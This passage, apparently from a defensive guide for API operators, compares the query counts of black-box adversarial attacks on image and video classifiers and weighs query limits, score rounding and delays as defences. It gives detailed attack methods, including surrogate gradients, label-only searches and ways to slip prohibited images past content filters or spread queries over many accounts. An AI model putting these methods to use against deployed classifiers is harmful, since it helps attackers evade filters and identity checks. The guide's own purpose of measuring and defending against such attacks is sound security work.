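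On the three classifiers from the bandit tests, again with ε = 0.05, Square Attack averaged 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on a version of VGG-16, compared with 957, 727 and 394 for the bandit attack. Square Attack failed on at most 0.3% of the images. Its median on VGG-16 was one query, so the random stripes alone fooled the model on at least half the images. These counts depend on the generous ε, and an attacker should expect to need more queries with the more common 8/255, or about 0.03.

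Square Attack can also expose weaknesses that gradient-estimating attacks miss. Some defences cause gradient masking, which makes the slopes near an image uninformative without removing the adversarial examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that had been trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, using an ℓ2 limit of 2.5 and 10,000 queries per image. The classifier still got 32.4% of the images right after the bandit attack, but only 2.4% after Square Attack. An operator who tests a model only with a gradient-estimating attack could greatly overestimate how many queries an attack needs.

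SimBA, the simple black-box attack by Guo and colleagues, is simpler still. The attacker picks a direction at random from a set of perpendicular directions, adds a small step in that direction, and keeps the step if the probability of the correct class falls. Otherwise, the attacker tries subtracting the step, and if that fails too, moves on to another direction. The attack uses 1.4 to 1.5 queries per direction on average. Because the directions are perpendicular, T accepted steps of length 0.2 produce a total change of ℓ2 length 0.2 × √T, or 4 after 400 steps.

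In the basic version of SimBA, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. SimBA-DCT, the version with a data prior, instead uses waves from the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves from coarse to fine. It starts with the coarsest eighth of the waves and adds finer ones only when those run out. In a test on ResNet-50, either adding or subtracting the step lowered the probability of the correct class for 98% of the coarse waves but only 73% of the single pixels.

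| | SimBA | SimBA-DCT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, any wrong label: mean queries | 1,665 | 1,283 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label: median queries | 944 | 582 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label: success rate | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| ImageNet, chosen label: mean queries | 7,899 | 8,824 |
| ImageNet, chosen label: median queries | 7,038 | 4,854 |
| ImageNet, chosen label: success rate | 100% | 96.5% |
| Small images (CIFAR-10), chosen label: mean queries | 322 | 353 |

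In targeted attacks, coarse waves reduced the median query count by 31%, but the mean rose, and attacks on some images still failed after 60,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the data prior didn't reduce the number of queries, probably because 32 × 32 pixel images contain little fine detail for the attacker to ignore. Operators of models with small inputs shouldn't assume that data priors will reduce an attack's query count much below the baseline.

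Guo and colleagues also tested basic SimBA on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial API that returned a list of labels with scores. They tried to remove the top three labels from each of 50 images and succeeded on about 70% of the images within 5,000 queries. At their quoted price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, this cost at most $7.50 per image.

SimBA-DCT does worse than Square Attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested both on Inception v3 with an ℓ2 limit of 5 and a limit of 10,000 queries. SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images, compared with 7.1% for Square Attack. On the images where both attacks and the bandit attack succeeded, SimBA-DCT averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352. The researchers say SimBA likely does worse because it changes the image only a little at each step and can't undo a bad step later, since all its other directions are perpendicular to that step.

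Data priors also help when the attacker sees only labels. *QEBA* (2020) presents a label-only attack that draws its random changes from coarse waves. Keeping the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction, for example, would leave 56 × 56 × 3 = 9,408 unknowns in the running example, one-sixteenth of the original.

### Motion as a prior for video

Video classifiers have far larger inputs than image classifiers. A clip of 16 frames, each the size of the running example's photograph, contains about 2.4 million values. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) reports that V-BAD, the first black-box attack on such models, needed only 34,000 to 84,000 queries on average for a targeted attack, with a success rate above 93%. V-BAD starts from a transfer prior, the gradients computed on image classifiers.

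Zhang and colleagues used the movement in the clip instead. Their attack works out how far each part of the picture moves between frames. It then arranges its random noise so that pixels with the same movement get the same value, and feeds this noise into the two-query bandit update. Finding the movement requires no queries, and compressed video files already store it for blocks of 16 × 16 pixels.

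They took one random clip from each category of four datasets and attacked two classifiers, I3D and TSN2D, with a cap of 60,000 queries. Failed attacks count as 60,000 queries in the averages. Here are four of the eight comparisons, with success rates in brackets.

| Dataset and classifier | NES | Bandit attack | Bandit attack with motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something V2, I3D | 11,552 (87%) | 968 (100%) | 592 (100%) |
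| HMDB-51, I3D | 13,237 (84%) | 4,549 (99.8%) | 3,915 (100%) |
| Kinetics-400, TSN2D | 20,698 (72%) | 6,149 (97.5%) | 1,715 (99.8%) |
| UCF-101, TSN2D | 41,328 (35%) | 24,890 (66%) | 5,353 (99%) |

Across all eight comparisons, using motion cut the bandit attack's queries by between 14% and about 80%. This range is wide, so the reduction for a new model is hard to predict.

It is also uncertain how much of the saving comes from motion itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the real motion values with artificial ones. On 80 Kinetics-400 clips and the I3D classifier, the average rose from 3,089 queries to 10,250 with random values, and to 8,610 with values that increased steadily from pixel to pixel. But in both artificial versions, neighbouring pixels in the moving areas no longer share a value. The results therefore show that the pattern matters, but they don't separate the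 effect of motion from the effect of changing pixels in blocks, which had already helped with photographs.

Changing only part of the clip also shrinks the search. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) describes an attack that selects the most eye-catching regions of the most important frames. It used over 28% fewer queries for untargeted attacks on two datasets, and it needs only the top label and its probability, which many APIs return.

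### Where the counts stand in 2025 and 2026

The results for the bandit attack, SimBA and Square Attack date from 2018 to 2020, and it is unclear how much the best attack of 2026 would improve on them. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still describes SimBA as a strong baseline among black-box attacks. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) combines random directions with surrogate gradients for the harder label-only case. It evaluates its estimates by their expected squared alignment, the measure Cheng and colleagues used.

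Mahmood and Rathbun reviewed 20 black-box attacks and found that papers often don't compare their attack with other leading ones, so the smallest query count in recent papers isn't enough to show which attack needs the fewest queries.

An operator can still use the older counts as an upper bound on the queries an attacker needs, because anyone can download Square Attack and run it. For an untargeted attack at ε = 0.05 on an undefended ImageNet classifier that returns full scores, that bound is a median of 1 to 24 queries and a mean of 31 to 197, depending on the model. A cap of 1,000 queries a day would not interrupt most of these attacks.

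## How knowledge from other models lowers the count

An attacker can also get a prior from another model. The attacker can download a public image classifier as a surrogate and compute its exact gradient at the cat photograph without querying the target. This gradient, called a transfer prior, serves as a guess at the target's gradient.

The guess is informative because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar features. Two classifiers that learned to recognise tabby cats from similar photographs probably both rely on the ears and the stripes. A change that blurs the stripes raises the loss in both, so their gradients partly agree. The rest of each gradient depends on the model's design and on chance events in training, and there is little reason for those parts to match. The alignment between the two gradients, α, can therefore be far below 1, but the guess is still better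 than a random direction if α exceeds 0.0026, the typical alignment of a random direction in the running example.

### Attacks that use only the surrogate

A pure transfer attack spends its only query on the finished image. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) describes a common version that uses momentum. At each step the attacker computes the surrogate's gradient, scales it to length 1 and adds it to a running total:

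new total = μ × old total + (surrogate's gradient / its length).

The constant μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. The attacker then moves the image along the new total, which changes less from step to step than the gradient does. Computing the gradient on slightly shifted copies of the image also makes the altered image more likely to fool other models.

In a pure transfer attack, the attacker gets no feedback from the target while crafting the image. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) points out that such an attack can't be corrected when the surrogate's gradient leads to images that the target still classifies correctly. Success therefore depends heavily on which surrogate and target are paired. For example, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020)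 reports weaker transfer from some surrogates to MobileNetV2, a small classifier.

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) measured this unevenness on 1,000 images. The table gives success rates for DiffAttack, a transfer attack that edits images with a diffusion model and has no fixed ε. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, Swin and DeiT are transformers, and ViM has a third type of architecture.

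| Surrogate | Target: ResNet-50 | Target: ConvNeXt | Target: Swin | Target: DeiT | Target: an adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 78.9% | (same model) | 88.2% | 78.4% | 59.4% |
| Swin | 54.1% | 67.2% | (same model) | 63.9% | 39.7% |
| ViM | 51.0% | 49.7% | 57.1% | 63.4% | 40.4% |

How well an attack transfers between two models depends on which one it was made on. Adversarial images made on ConvNeXt fooled Swin 88% of the time, while those made on Swin fooled ConvNeXt 67% of the time. An operator therefore can't infer the risk from one surrogate. If the first query fails, an attacker can combine the surrogate with further queries.

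### What one good guess is worth

Suppose the attacker has score access. Let p be the surrogate's gradient and g the target's, both scaled to length 1, so that g · p = α. Then g splits into a part along p and a part perpendicular to it:

g = αp + √(1 − α²) r,

where r has length 1 and is perpendicular to p. Measuring the slope along p recovers the first part. The attacker uses the other q − 1 measurements on random directions that are perpendicular to p and to each other. Those directions and r all lie in a space of d − 1 dimensions. By the argument that gave q/d for an attacker without a prior, the measurements capture an average share of (q − 1)/(d − 1) of r's squared length. Adding the two parts gives

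E[alignment²] = α² + (1 − α²)(q − 1)/(d − 1).

This is the rule Cheng and colleagues give for adding a prior in their 2021 analysis, except that q now includes the prior. Without a prior, the attacker needs α²d random directions to reach a squared alignment of α², so one measurement along the surrogate's gradient achieves the same alignment as α²d measurements along random directions.

| Alignment of the surrogate (α) | Random directions of equal value, d = 150,528 |
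|---|---|
| 0.0026 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 376 |
| 0.1 | 1,505 |
| 0.2 | 6,021 |
| 0.3 | 13,548 |

A surrogate with an alignment of 0.1, whose gradient is 84 degrees away from the true one, helps the attacker as much as 1,505 random directions would. Adding 100 random directions to it raises the alignment only from 0.100 to 0.103. For a given alignment, a surrogate replaces more random directions when the input is larger. On 32 × 32 pixel images, where d = 3,072, a surrogate with the same alignment replaces only 31 random directions.

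Under score access, a surrogate with an α of zero wastes only one query per step, as a useless time prior does. If α is negative, the measured slope is also negative, so the attacker moves in the opposite direction.

The figure of 1,505 directions doesn't apply to every step, because a surrogate's error doesn't cancel over many steps as the errors from fresh random directions mostly do. If both gradients stay fixed, 100 steps along p still have an alignment of 0.1, because every step repeats the same error. In a real attack, the surrogate's gradient changes as the image does, so later steps provide some new information, but less than you would expect from the table.

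### How P-RGF weighs the surrogate

P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free), the attack by Cheng, Dong and colleagues, estimates how good the surrogate is and uses that estimate to set how much it relies on the surrogate. The slope along p equals α times the length of the target's gradient, so the attacker needs that length to find α. The average squared slope along a random direction is the squared length divided by d. The attacker estimates the length by measuring the slopes along 10 random directions, averaging their squares, multiplying by d and taking the square root. With 10 directions the typical error is about 22%, which the researchers found accurate enough. They repeated the measurement only once every 10 steps because the length changes slowly.

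The attacker then sets a weight λ between 0 and 1 and builds 50 probe directions,

uᵢ = √λ p + √(1 − λ) ξᵢ,

where each ξᵢ is a random direction perpendicular to p. The rest works much as in NES.

The best λ depends on α, d and the number of probes q. The surrogate gets no weight when α² is at most 1/(d + 2q − 2), and all the weight when α² is at least (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2). With 50 probes in the running example, the attacker ignores the surrogate if its alignment is below 0.0026 and relies on it alone if the alignment is above 0.026. Relying on the surrogate alone removes the 50 probes, so a step takes about three queries instead of about 53.

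The test used 1,000 ImageNet images, a cap of 10,000 queries and ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The ℓ2 limit was √(0.001d), or 12.3 in the running example, a typical shift of about 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. This limit is more than twice the limit of 5 in the Square Attack tests, so the two sets of query counts aren't comparable. Each cell gives the success rate of untargeted attacks and the mean number of queries for those that succeeded.

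| Attack | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 673 |
| Surrogate, λ fixed at 0.5 | 96.5%, 1,119 | 97.8%, 710 | 98.7%, 635 |
| Surrogate, λ fixed at 0.05 | 97.8%, 1,021 | 99.7%, 624 | 99.3%, 511 |
| Surrogate, λ set from α (P-RGF) | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 331 | 99.6%, 265 |
| Data prior only | 99.1%, 910 | 100%, 372 | 99.7%, 429 |
| P-RGF with data prior | 99.1%, 649 | 99.8%, 250 | 99.6%, 232 |

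P-RGF cut the mean number of queries by 43% on Inception v3, 56% on VGG-16 and 61% on ResNet-50. Counting 10,000 queries for each failed attack shrinks these reductions only slightly, to 39%, 52% and 57% per adversarial example obtained. The reduction was largest on ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate. Three targets are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this result if similar designs have similar gradients.

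Much of the gain came from choosing the weight well. With λ fixed at 0.5, the surrogate cut queries by only 5% to 15% and made the attack fail more often on all three models. An operator who tests with a fixed weight could wrongly conclude that public models do little to help an attacker.

The savings from the transfer prior and the data prior overlap, although the paper calls the two priors "orthogonal". On ResNet-50, the data prior alone cut queries by 36% and the surrogate alone by 61%. If these savings were independent, an attack using both priors would have needed about 170 queries on average, but the measured mean was 232. This makes sense if the surrogate's gradient already contains some of the structure that the data prior supplies.

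The researchers also tracked the surrogate's alignment during attacks on Inception v3. Both the alignment and the best λ fell as the attacks went on. The surrogate therefore speeds up the early steps most, and a long attack has to rely increasingly on random directions.

Operators sometimes alter each input before classifying it, to disrupt small adversarial changes. Against a defence that does this at random, the attack without a prior succeeded on 19.5% of images within 10,000 queries, and P-RGF succeeded on 60.4%. Adding the data prior to both attacks raised these rates to 54.9% and 82.3%. Random changes to the input add errors to every slope the attacker measures, but they don't affect a gradient computed on the attacker's own machine. The surrogate also raised success from 41.5% to 61.4% against JPEG compression, but only from 50.3% to 51.4% against a network that removes noise from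 the input. For all these tests, the attackers smoothed the surrogate's gradient, which works better against such defences.

In *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks Guided by a Transfer-based Prior*, Dong, Cheng and colleagues (2022) later added a second version that averages gradients instead of biasing the probes. They report that both versions need far fewer queries than competing attacks.

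### Surrogates when the API returns only labels

An attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes of the loss, but can pick a direction, move the original photograph along it until the label changes, and measure the distance. The attacker then looks for the direction with the shortest distance by estimating the gradient of this distance with respect to the direction. Measuring one distance takes a binary search, which typically requires tens of queries.

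Sign-OPT, an attack without a prior, avoids most of these searches. The attacker tilts the current direction slightly and sends one image at the old distance. If the image still has its original label, the boundary is farther away in the tilted direction; otherwise it is nearer. This reveals the sign of the slope but not its size. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* derives the cost of the missing information. With q perpendicular random directions,

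E[alignment²] = [(2/π)(q − 1) + 1] / d,

or about 64% of the q/d that an attacker gets by measuring full slopes.

In the paper's own attack, Prior-OPT, the attacker adds the surrogates' gradients to the random directions and approximates the projection of the true gradient onto the space they span. The attacker measures the slope along each surrogate's gradient accurately with a binary search. For the random directions, the attacker uses one query each to find the sign of the slope, combines the directions into one using those signs, and measures the slope along the result with one more binary search. The final estimate weights each surrogate's gradient by its measured slope, so the attacker doesn't need to know any α in advance.

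The Prior-Sign-OPT variant would waste a good surrogate because it weights by sign alone. It gives each surrogate one query and the same weight as a random direction, so with the 200 directions that the researchers used, even a surrogate whose gradient matched the target's perfectly would give an alignment of only 1/√200, or about 0.07.

Accurate weights take more queries under label-only access than under score access. If a binary search takes 20 queries, one surrogate raises the number of queries per estimate from 200 to 239, and five raise it to 315. A useless surrogate therefore wastes tens of queries per step, compared with one under score access.

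The researchers tested Prior-OPT on 1,000 ImageNet images and measured the mean ℓ2 distance between each original and the best adversarial example found so far. An attack counted as successful if its distance was below the limit used in the P-RGF tests, which is 12.3 for images of this size. The table shows untargeted attacks on two of the target models.

| Surrogates | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries | ResNet-101, 2,000 queries | ResNet-101, 10,000 queries |
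|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Sign-OPT) | 53.40 | 9.90 | 21.24 | 4.75 |
| 1 | 39.45 | 9.63 | 7.10 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 17.98 | 4.90 | 6.47 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 13.88 | 3.69 | 5.35 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 12.65 | 2.85 | 5.22 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 12.07 | 2.58 | 5.40 | 1.61 |

On Swin, five surrogates brought the mean distance to 12.07 after 2,000 queries. Sign-OPT needed 8,000 queries to reach 12.41, so the surrogates cut the number of queries needed to about a quarter.

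The kind of surrogate seems to matter more than the number. Against ResNet-101, the first surrogate, the closely related ResNet-50, gave most of the improvement. The distance after 2,000 queries was already smaller than Sign-OPT's after 5,000, and the fifth surrogate didn't reduce it further. Against Swin, ResNet-50 was again the first surrogate but made almost no difference by 10,000 queries. Using two surrogates halved the distance. The second in the paper's list is ConViT, a transformer like Swin.

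### When the wrong surrogate makes an attack worse

ViT, an early vision transformer, shows the same effect more sharply. These are again mean distances in untargeted attacks.

| Attack on ViT | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT, no surrogate | 51.12 | 25.29 | 8.56 | 4.572 |
| Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 | 42.84 | 22.70 | 8.85 | 5.195 |
| Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 and ConViT | 26.50 | 11.29 | 4.93 | 3.609 |

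Using ResNet-50 as the only surrogate helped the attack for the first 2,000 queries, but by 5,000 it was doing worse than with no surrogate. Adding ConViT as a second surrogate reversed this.

In theory such a failure should be rare. The paper shows that Prior-OPT gives a better estimate than Sign-OPT whenever the average squared alignment of the surrogates exceeds about 2/(πd), which here requires an alignment of only 0.002. But that comparison assumes both methods use the same number of directions, and it ignores the binary searches. If two searches add 40 queries, each of which could have tested another random direction, the surrogate needs an alignment of about 0.013 for Prior-OPT to match Sign-OPT. ResNet-50's alignment with ViT may well fall below that late in the attack, since P-RGF's surrogate also became less useful over time. Errors in the measured slopes could also have contributed.

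Targeted attacks gained less from surrogates. After 20,000 queries against ViT, Sign-OPT reached a mean distance of 8.27, while Prior-OPT reached 11.07 with one surrogate and 12.65 with two. Prior-Sign-OPT reached 7.54 with the same two surrogates, only 9% below Sign-OPT. One possible reason is that a direction that leads to the desired label in the target model may not lead to that label in the surrogate. The attacker then has to aim for a different class on the surrogate, which makes the surrogate's gradient a poorer guess at the target's.

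SQBA, an earlier attack designed for small query budgets, did better than Prior-OPT on ViT at 1,000 queries in the Prior-OPT paper's own results. SQBA reached a mean distance of 12.89 with ConViT as its surrogate, while Prior-OPT was still at 26.50 with two surrogates. The paper's claim that Prior-OPT significantly surpasses all other methods in untargeted attacks therefore doesn't hold at every budget. An operator considering a limit near 1,000 queries should test with SQBA as well.

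### Priors that an attacker trains in advance

A surrogate's gradient applies to one image at a time. An attacker can also train a generative model beforehand to produce changes that tend to fool classifiers, and then use queries only to adapt its output. Song and colleagues compared four such attacks:

- AdvFlow starts from a pretrained image generator and adjusts it with NES queries.
- DifAttack learns to separate the features that fool a classifier from those that determine how the image looks, and searches only among the former.
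- CGAttack learns the distribution of successful changes on surrogates, keeps part of what it has learned and updates the rest with queries.
- MCGAttack trains its generator on several surrogates so that it adapts quickly to a new target.

Their own attack, ASA (adversarial scenario attack), needs no such training. Gemma 4 E4B, a language model that can process images, receives the photograph and proposes three edits: a new background, different weather, and a different material or colour. An image editor produces the three pictures. The attacker sends them to the target, computes the margin from the returned scores and tells the language model which edit worked best so it can propose a more specific one. The attack also combines edits and keeps a combination if it improves the margin.

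All five attacks had score access and at most 100 queries per image.

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on ConvNeXt | Success on Swin | Training beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | 18.6% | 5.8% | 4.1% | 11 minutes |
| DifAttack | 46.7% | 17.2% | 23.9% | 1.4 hours |
| CGAttack | 44.0% | 22.2% | 19.5% | 4.3 hours |
| MCGAttack | 82.6% | 49.4% | 23.8% | 19.3 hours |
| ASA | 94.1% | 87.2% | 89.3% | none |

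MCGAttack averaged only four queries per successful attack on ResNet-50, but it failed on three-quarters of the images against Swin. Learned priors thus transfer as unevenly as gradients do. Training the prior takes hours at most, and the attacker can reuse it on every later image.

ASA averaged 6 to 14 queries per success across eight classifiers, but these counts aren't directly comparable to those for attacks with a fixed ε, because ASA can visibly change the picture, for example by adding fog to a photograph of a car. On a measure of visual similarity where 1 means identical, ASA scored about 0.8, while the other four attacks scored at least 0.93. The language model that proposes the edits also checks whether the main object is still intact, so some of the successes may be pictures that people would find hard to label too. Still, an attacker who wants to get a prohibited picture past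 a filter may not care how many pixels change, and a limit of 100 queries per image offers little protection against such an attacker.

The edits also work on other pictures and other models. Song and colleagues applied the instructions that had fooled Swin, unchanged, to 21,500 new photographs of the same classes. Swin misclassified 36.7% of the edited photographs and ResNet-50 misclassified 49.5%, compared with 27.5% and 33.4% for instructions written without the guided search. These rates seem to include photographs that the models would have misclassified anyway, so the difference between guided and unguided instructions is more informative than either rate. An attacker could search for instructions on a public model and then send the target one query per photograph.

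### What public models mean for an operator

Any public model that resembles the target reduces the number of queries an attack needs, and an operator can measure the reduction. The operator has the true gradient and can download the same surrogates as an attacker. Computing both gradients on the API's own images gives their alignment α, and α²d is the number of random directions that the surrogate gradient replaces. Because alignment tends to fall during an attack, the operator should measure it at several points along the attack, not only at the original image.

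With several surrogates, the operator projects the true gradient onto the space spanned by the surrogates' gradients. If three surrogates have alignments of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.05 and their gradients are perpendicular, the squared alignments add up to 0.0269, which is equivalent to about 4,050 random directions in the running example. Gradients of related models usually overlap, so the real figure would be lower than this sum.

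These numbers show which public models are the most dangerous, but an operator still has to run the attacks to get a query count. Code is public for both P-RGF, which suits an API that returns scores, and Prior-OPT, which suits one that returns only labels. The operator should also run a pure transfer attack from each surrogate and record the share of images that fool the target on the first query.

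Keeping the model's design or training data secret offers limited protection. In tests of Prior-OPT, surrogates trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way helped attack CLIP, a model that learned from pairs of images and captions on the internet. Adding more surrogates helped further, although the tests used only images that CLIP and all the surrogates classified correctly. Mahmood and Rathbun describe DaST, an attack that trains a surrogate without any of the target's original training data.

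The surrogates in these experiments were separate models, some with quite different designs. Many operators build their classifier by fine-tuning a public model, which means training it further on their own data. An attacker who guesses which public model they used can download a surrogate much more similar to the target than ResNet-152 is to ResNet-50, and even ResNet-152 cut the mean query count against ResNet-50 from 673 to 265.

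## Setting a query limit and choosing what each answer reveals

An operator who knows how many queries an attack needs can convert that number into time. If the attack needs Q queries, each account may send L queries a day and the attacker has A accounts, then

days needed = Q / (L × A).

To finish within T days, the attacker needs Q / (L × T) accounts. The operator should measure Q with the strongest attack it can run, using every prior that a real attacker could have. Leaving out priors overestimates Q, which makes the limit too generous. In one test of Prior-OPT, surrogates cut the queries needed to about a quarter. A similar reduction would shorten a 24-day attack to six days.

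### A limit of 1,000 queries a day

The bandit attack with both priors averaged 1,117 queries on images where it succeeded, so one account would need just over a day. The wait could be much shorter if the allowance resets at midnight, because an attacker who starts at 11.55 p.m. can finish a few minutes later. A rolling 24-hour window enforces the full wait.

Label-only attacks can take much longer. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) report in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* that attacking an undefended model takes 20,000–24,000 queries with HopSkipJump, which estimates the direction of the decision boundary from labels, and 30,000–35,000 with the older Boundary Attack. At 1,000 queries a day, these attacks take three to five weeks.

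But *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports far lower counts for the same attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. HopSkipJump needed 1,752 queries and Boundary Attack 4,555 to bring the median change down to an ℓ2 length of 10. RayS, a label-only attack designed for the ℓ∞ limit, needed 328 queries to reach a median change of 8/255.

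| Attack | Queries | Days, one account | Days, fifty accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS (Debenedetti and colleagues) | 328 | 0.3 | under 0.01 |
| Bandit attack with both priors | 1,117 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| HopSkipJump (Debenedetti and colleagues) | 1,752 | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| Boundary Attack (Debenedetti and colleagues) | 4,555 | 4.6 | 0.09 |
| HopSkipJump (Lee and colleagues) | 20,000–24,000 | 20–24 | 0.4–0.5 |
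| Boundary Attack (Lee and colleagues) | 30,000–35,000 | 30–35 | 0.6–0.7 |

These counts come from different set-ups, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. Much of the gap between the two HopSkipJump counts probably comes from how small the change to the input had to be, because label-only attacks keep shrinking it for as long as they run. In tests in *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025), HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 2.2 after what works out to roughly 6,700 queries. An operator therefore has to decide how large a change would still be useful to an attacker before estimating whether label-only attacks take hours or weeks.

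With fifty accounts, every attack in the table fits into the first day's allowance.

### Choosing the number to protect against

The averages in the table matter less if the attacker can switch to easier images. If a share p of the images succumb within b queries, giving up on each image after b queries costs at most b/p queries per success. Suppose an operator's own tests give these success rates:

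| Attacker stops after | Success rate | Queries per success, at most | Successes per day at 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 queries | 10% | 200 | 5 |
| 100 queries | 30% | 333 | 3 |
| 500 queries | 60% | 833 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 queries | 90% | 5,556 | 0.2 |

An attacker who wants to get any prohibited picture past a filter would stop after 20 queries on each one and succeed about five times a day. But an attacker who has to pass a face check as a particular person can't switch images, so its operator should look at the success rate at each query budget instead.

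An operator can use the same numbers to calculate how low a limit would have to be. Suppose the operator wants an attacker with fifty accounts to need 30 days for an attack. If the attack takes 20,000 queries, the limit is 20,000 / (50 × 30), or about 13 queries a day per account. If it takes 100 queries, the limit is one query per account every 15 days, which no customer would accept.

An attack on an API that returns scores can realistically succeed in about 100 queries. Eykholt and colleagues ran Square Attack 100 times against a classifier of small CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 8/255. Every run succeeded, taking 63 queries on average. At that rate, an account limited to 1,000 queries a day could produce about 15 adversarial examples daily. A typical image may need more queries, since the model still classified 43% of images correctly under Square Attack in the paper's separate accuracy test.

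### What the limit should count

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, recommends limiting how often each account and internet address can test inputs against a classifier, and says such limits are a major reason for the black markets in accounts and addresses. Attackers respond to limits by opening more accounts, so a per-account limit is less effective when accounts are cheap.

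The operator can instead count queries per payment identity, per input or across all users. To compare these, suppose an attacker has fifty accounts paid for with five cards and needs 24,000 queries to fool the model on one image. The API receives a million legitimate queries a day.

| Limit | Queries a day the attacker can send about the image | Days for 24,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 per account | 50,000 | 0.5 |
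| 1,000 per payment identity | 5,000 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 per input, all accounts together | 1,000 | 24 |
| 1.2 million across all users | about 200,000 | 0.1 |

A limit per payment identity helps if cards are harder to get than accounts. It does nothing on a free tier that requires no card, and some attackers use stolen cards. According to Bursztein, when the price of bitcoin rose in 2017, attackers tried to get free computing time on Google Cloud through the free tier, stolen credit cards and hijacked customer accounts. A hijacked account has a genuine payment history. The limit can also hurt a large company that pays for several departments with one card.

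A limit on queries per input works even if the attacker opens many accounts, provided it counts queries from all of them. It can also be much lower than a limit per account, because few customers have a reason to submit the same photograph hundreds of times. At 20 queries per image per day, the attack in the table would take 1,200 days. But the attacker changes the image slightly before each query, so enforcing the limit requires a form of similarity detection to recognise near-duplicates. The limit is also weak against an attacker with many images to choose from. Square Attack's median on undefended ImageNet classifiers was between 1 and 24 queries at ε = 0.05, so the attack would succeed on many images within the first day's 20 queries.

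A query limit shared by all users protects the operator's servers and budget more than the model. It has to be high enough for legitimate traffic, and an attack easily fits under a limit that high. Even an attack that takes 24,000 queries would use only 2.4% of a limit of one million. An attacker could also use up the limit on purpose and shut out customers.

### Attacks that need almost no queries

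No query limit can stop a transfer attack that succeeds on its first query, because a useful service has to answer at least one. Lowering the limit from 1,000 to 10 would stop nearly all the attacks in the first table but would have no effect on this one.

A limit still matters when the first attempt fails, because the attacker then has to send more candidates or start a query-based attack from the surrogate's gradient, and both use up queries. But even the strictest limit can't reduce the share of images that fool the model on the first query. If that share is 30%, the operator would have to change the model or check the images in some other way to bring it down to 20%.

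A query limit slows down an attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's answers, but the attacker trains it only once, so the operator should weigh that one-time effort against the combined value of all the later attacks.

### Returning the label without the scores

A tolerable query limit can't stop an attack that takes 63 queries, so operators also try to make attacks need more queries. The simplest way is to stop returning scores. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, estimate that strong attacks need dozens of queries with scores and thousands without them.

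The increase from removing scores can be smaller. RayS needed 328 queries, about 30 times Square Attack's median of 11 on a ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05. The true ratio is probably lower, because RayS had to meet a tighter perturbation limit of 8/255. Removing the scores is still worth doing where customers don't need them, but a daily limit of 1,000 queries would still let one account run RayS three times.

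Many customers need the scores, for example to send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) is about classifiers that must return them.

Bursztein also suggests delaying the feedback. Extra accounts don't always help an attacker get around a delay, as they do with a limit. Square Attack chooses each change after seeing the previous answer, so with a delay of one minute, 63 queries take about an hour however many accounts the attacker has. HopSkipJump sends many probes that don't depend on one another, so a delay slows it far less. A delay suits a service that reviews uploads in the background, but not one that has to answer while a customer waits.

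### Rounding the scores

Rounding the scores is a compromise between returning them in full and withholding them. Lee and colleagues write that an operator can easily defend against score-based attacks by truncating the probabilities or adding noise to them. They don't test this, and the effect of either defense depends on how much the attacker's changes move the score.

In the finite-difference example, the model gave the cat photograph an 80% probability of "tabby cat", and raising one colour value by 0.001 lowered that probability by about 0.0003. If the API rounds to two decimals, it returns 0.80 for both images, and the attacker learns nothing from comparing them. The attacker has to make larger changes to see a difference.

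Square Attack makes large changes to the input. If one square lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.75, rounding to two decimals doesn't hide the drop. Rounding can still slow such an attack at the start if the model returns a probability above 0.995, because every probability in that range appears as 1.00.

Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector of sexual images that rounds much more coarsely, returning only a whole number from 1 to 5 for how likely an image is to contain adult content. They counted 4 and 5 as a detection and ran RayS, which needs no finer information. RayS took 225 queries to bring the median change down to 32/255, four times the usual 8/255. The attack was harder than on the research models. The researchers suspect this was because the service accepts only ordinary image files, in which a colour value can't change by less than 1/255, so the coarse scores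 may have contributed little.

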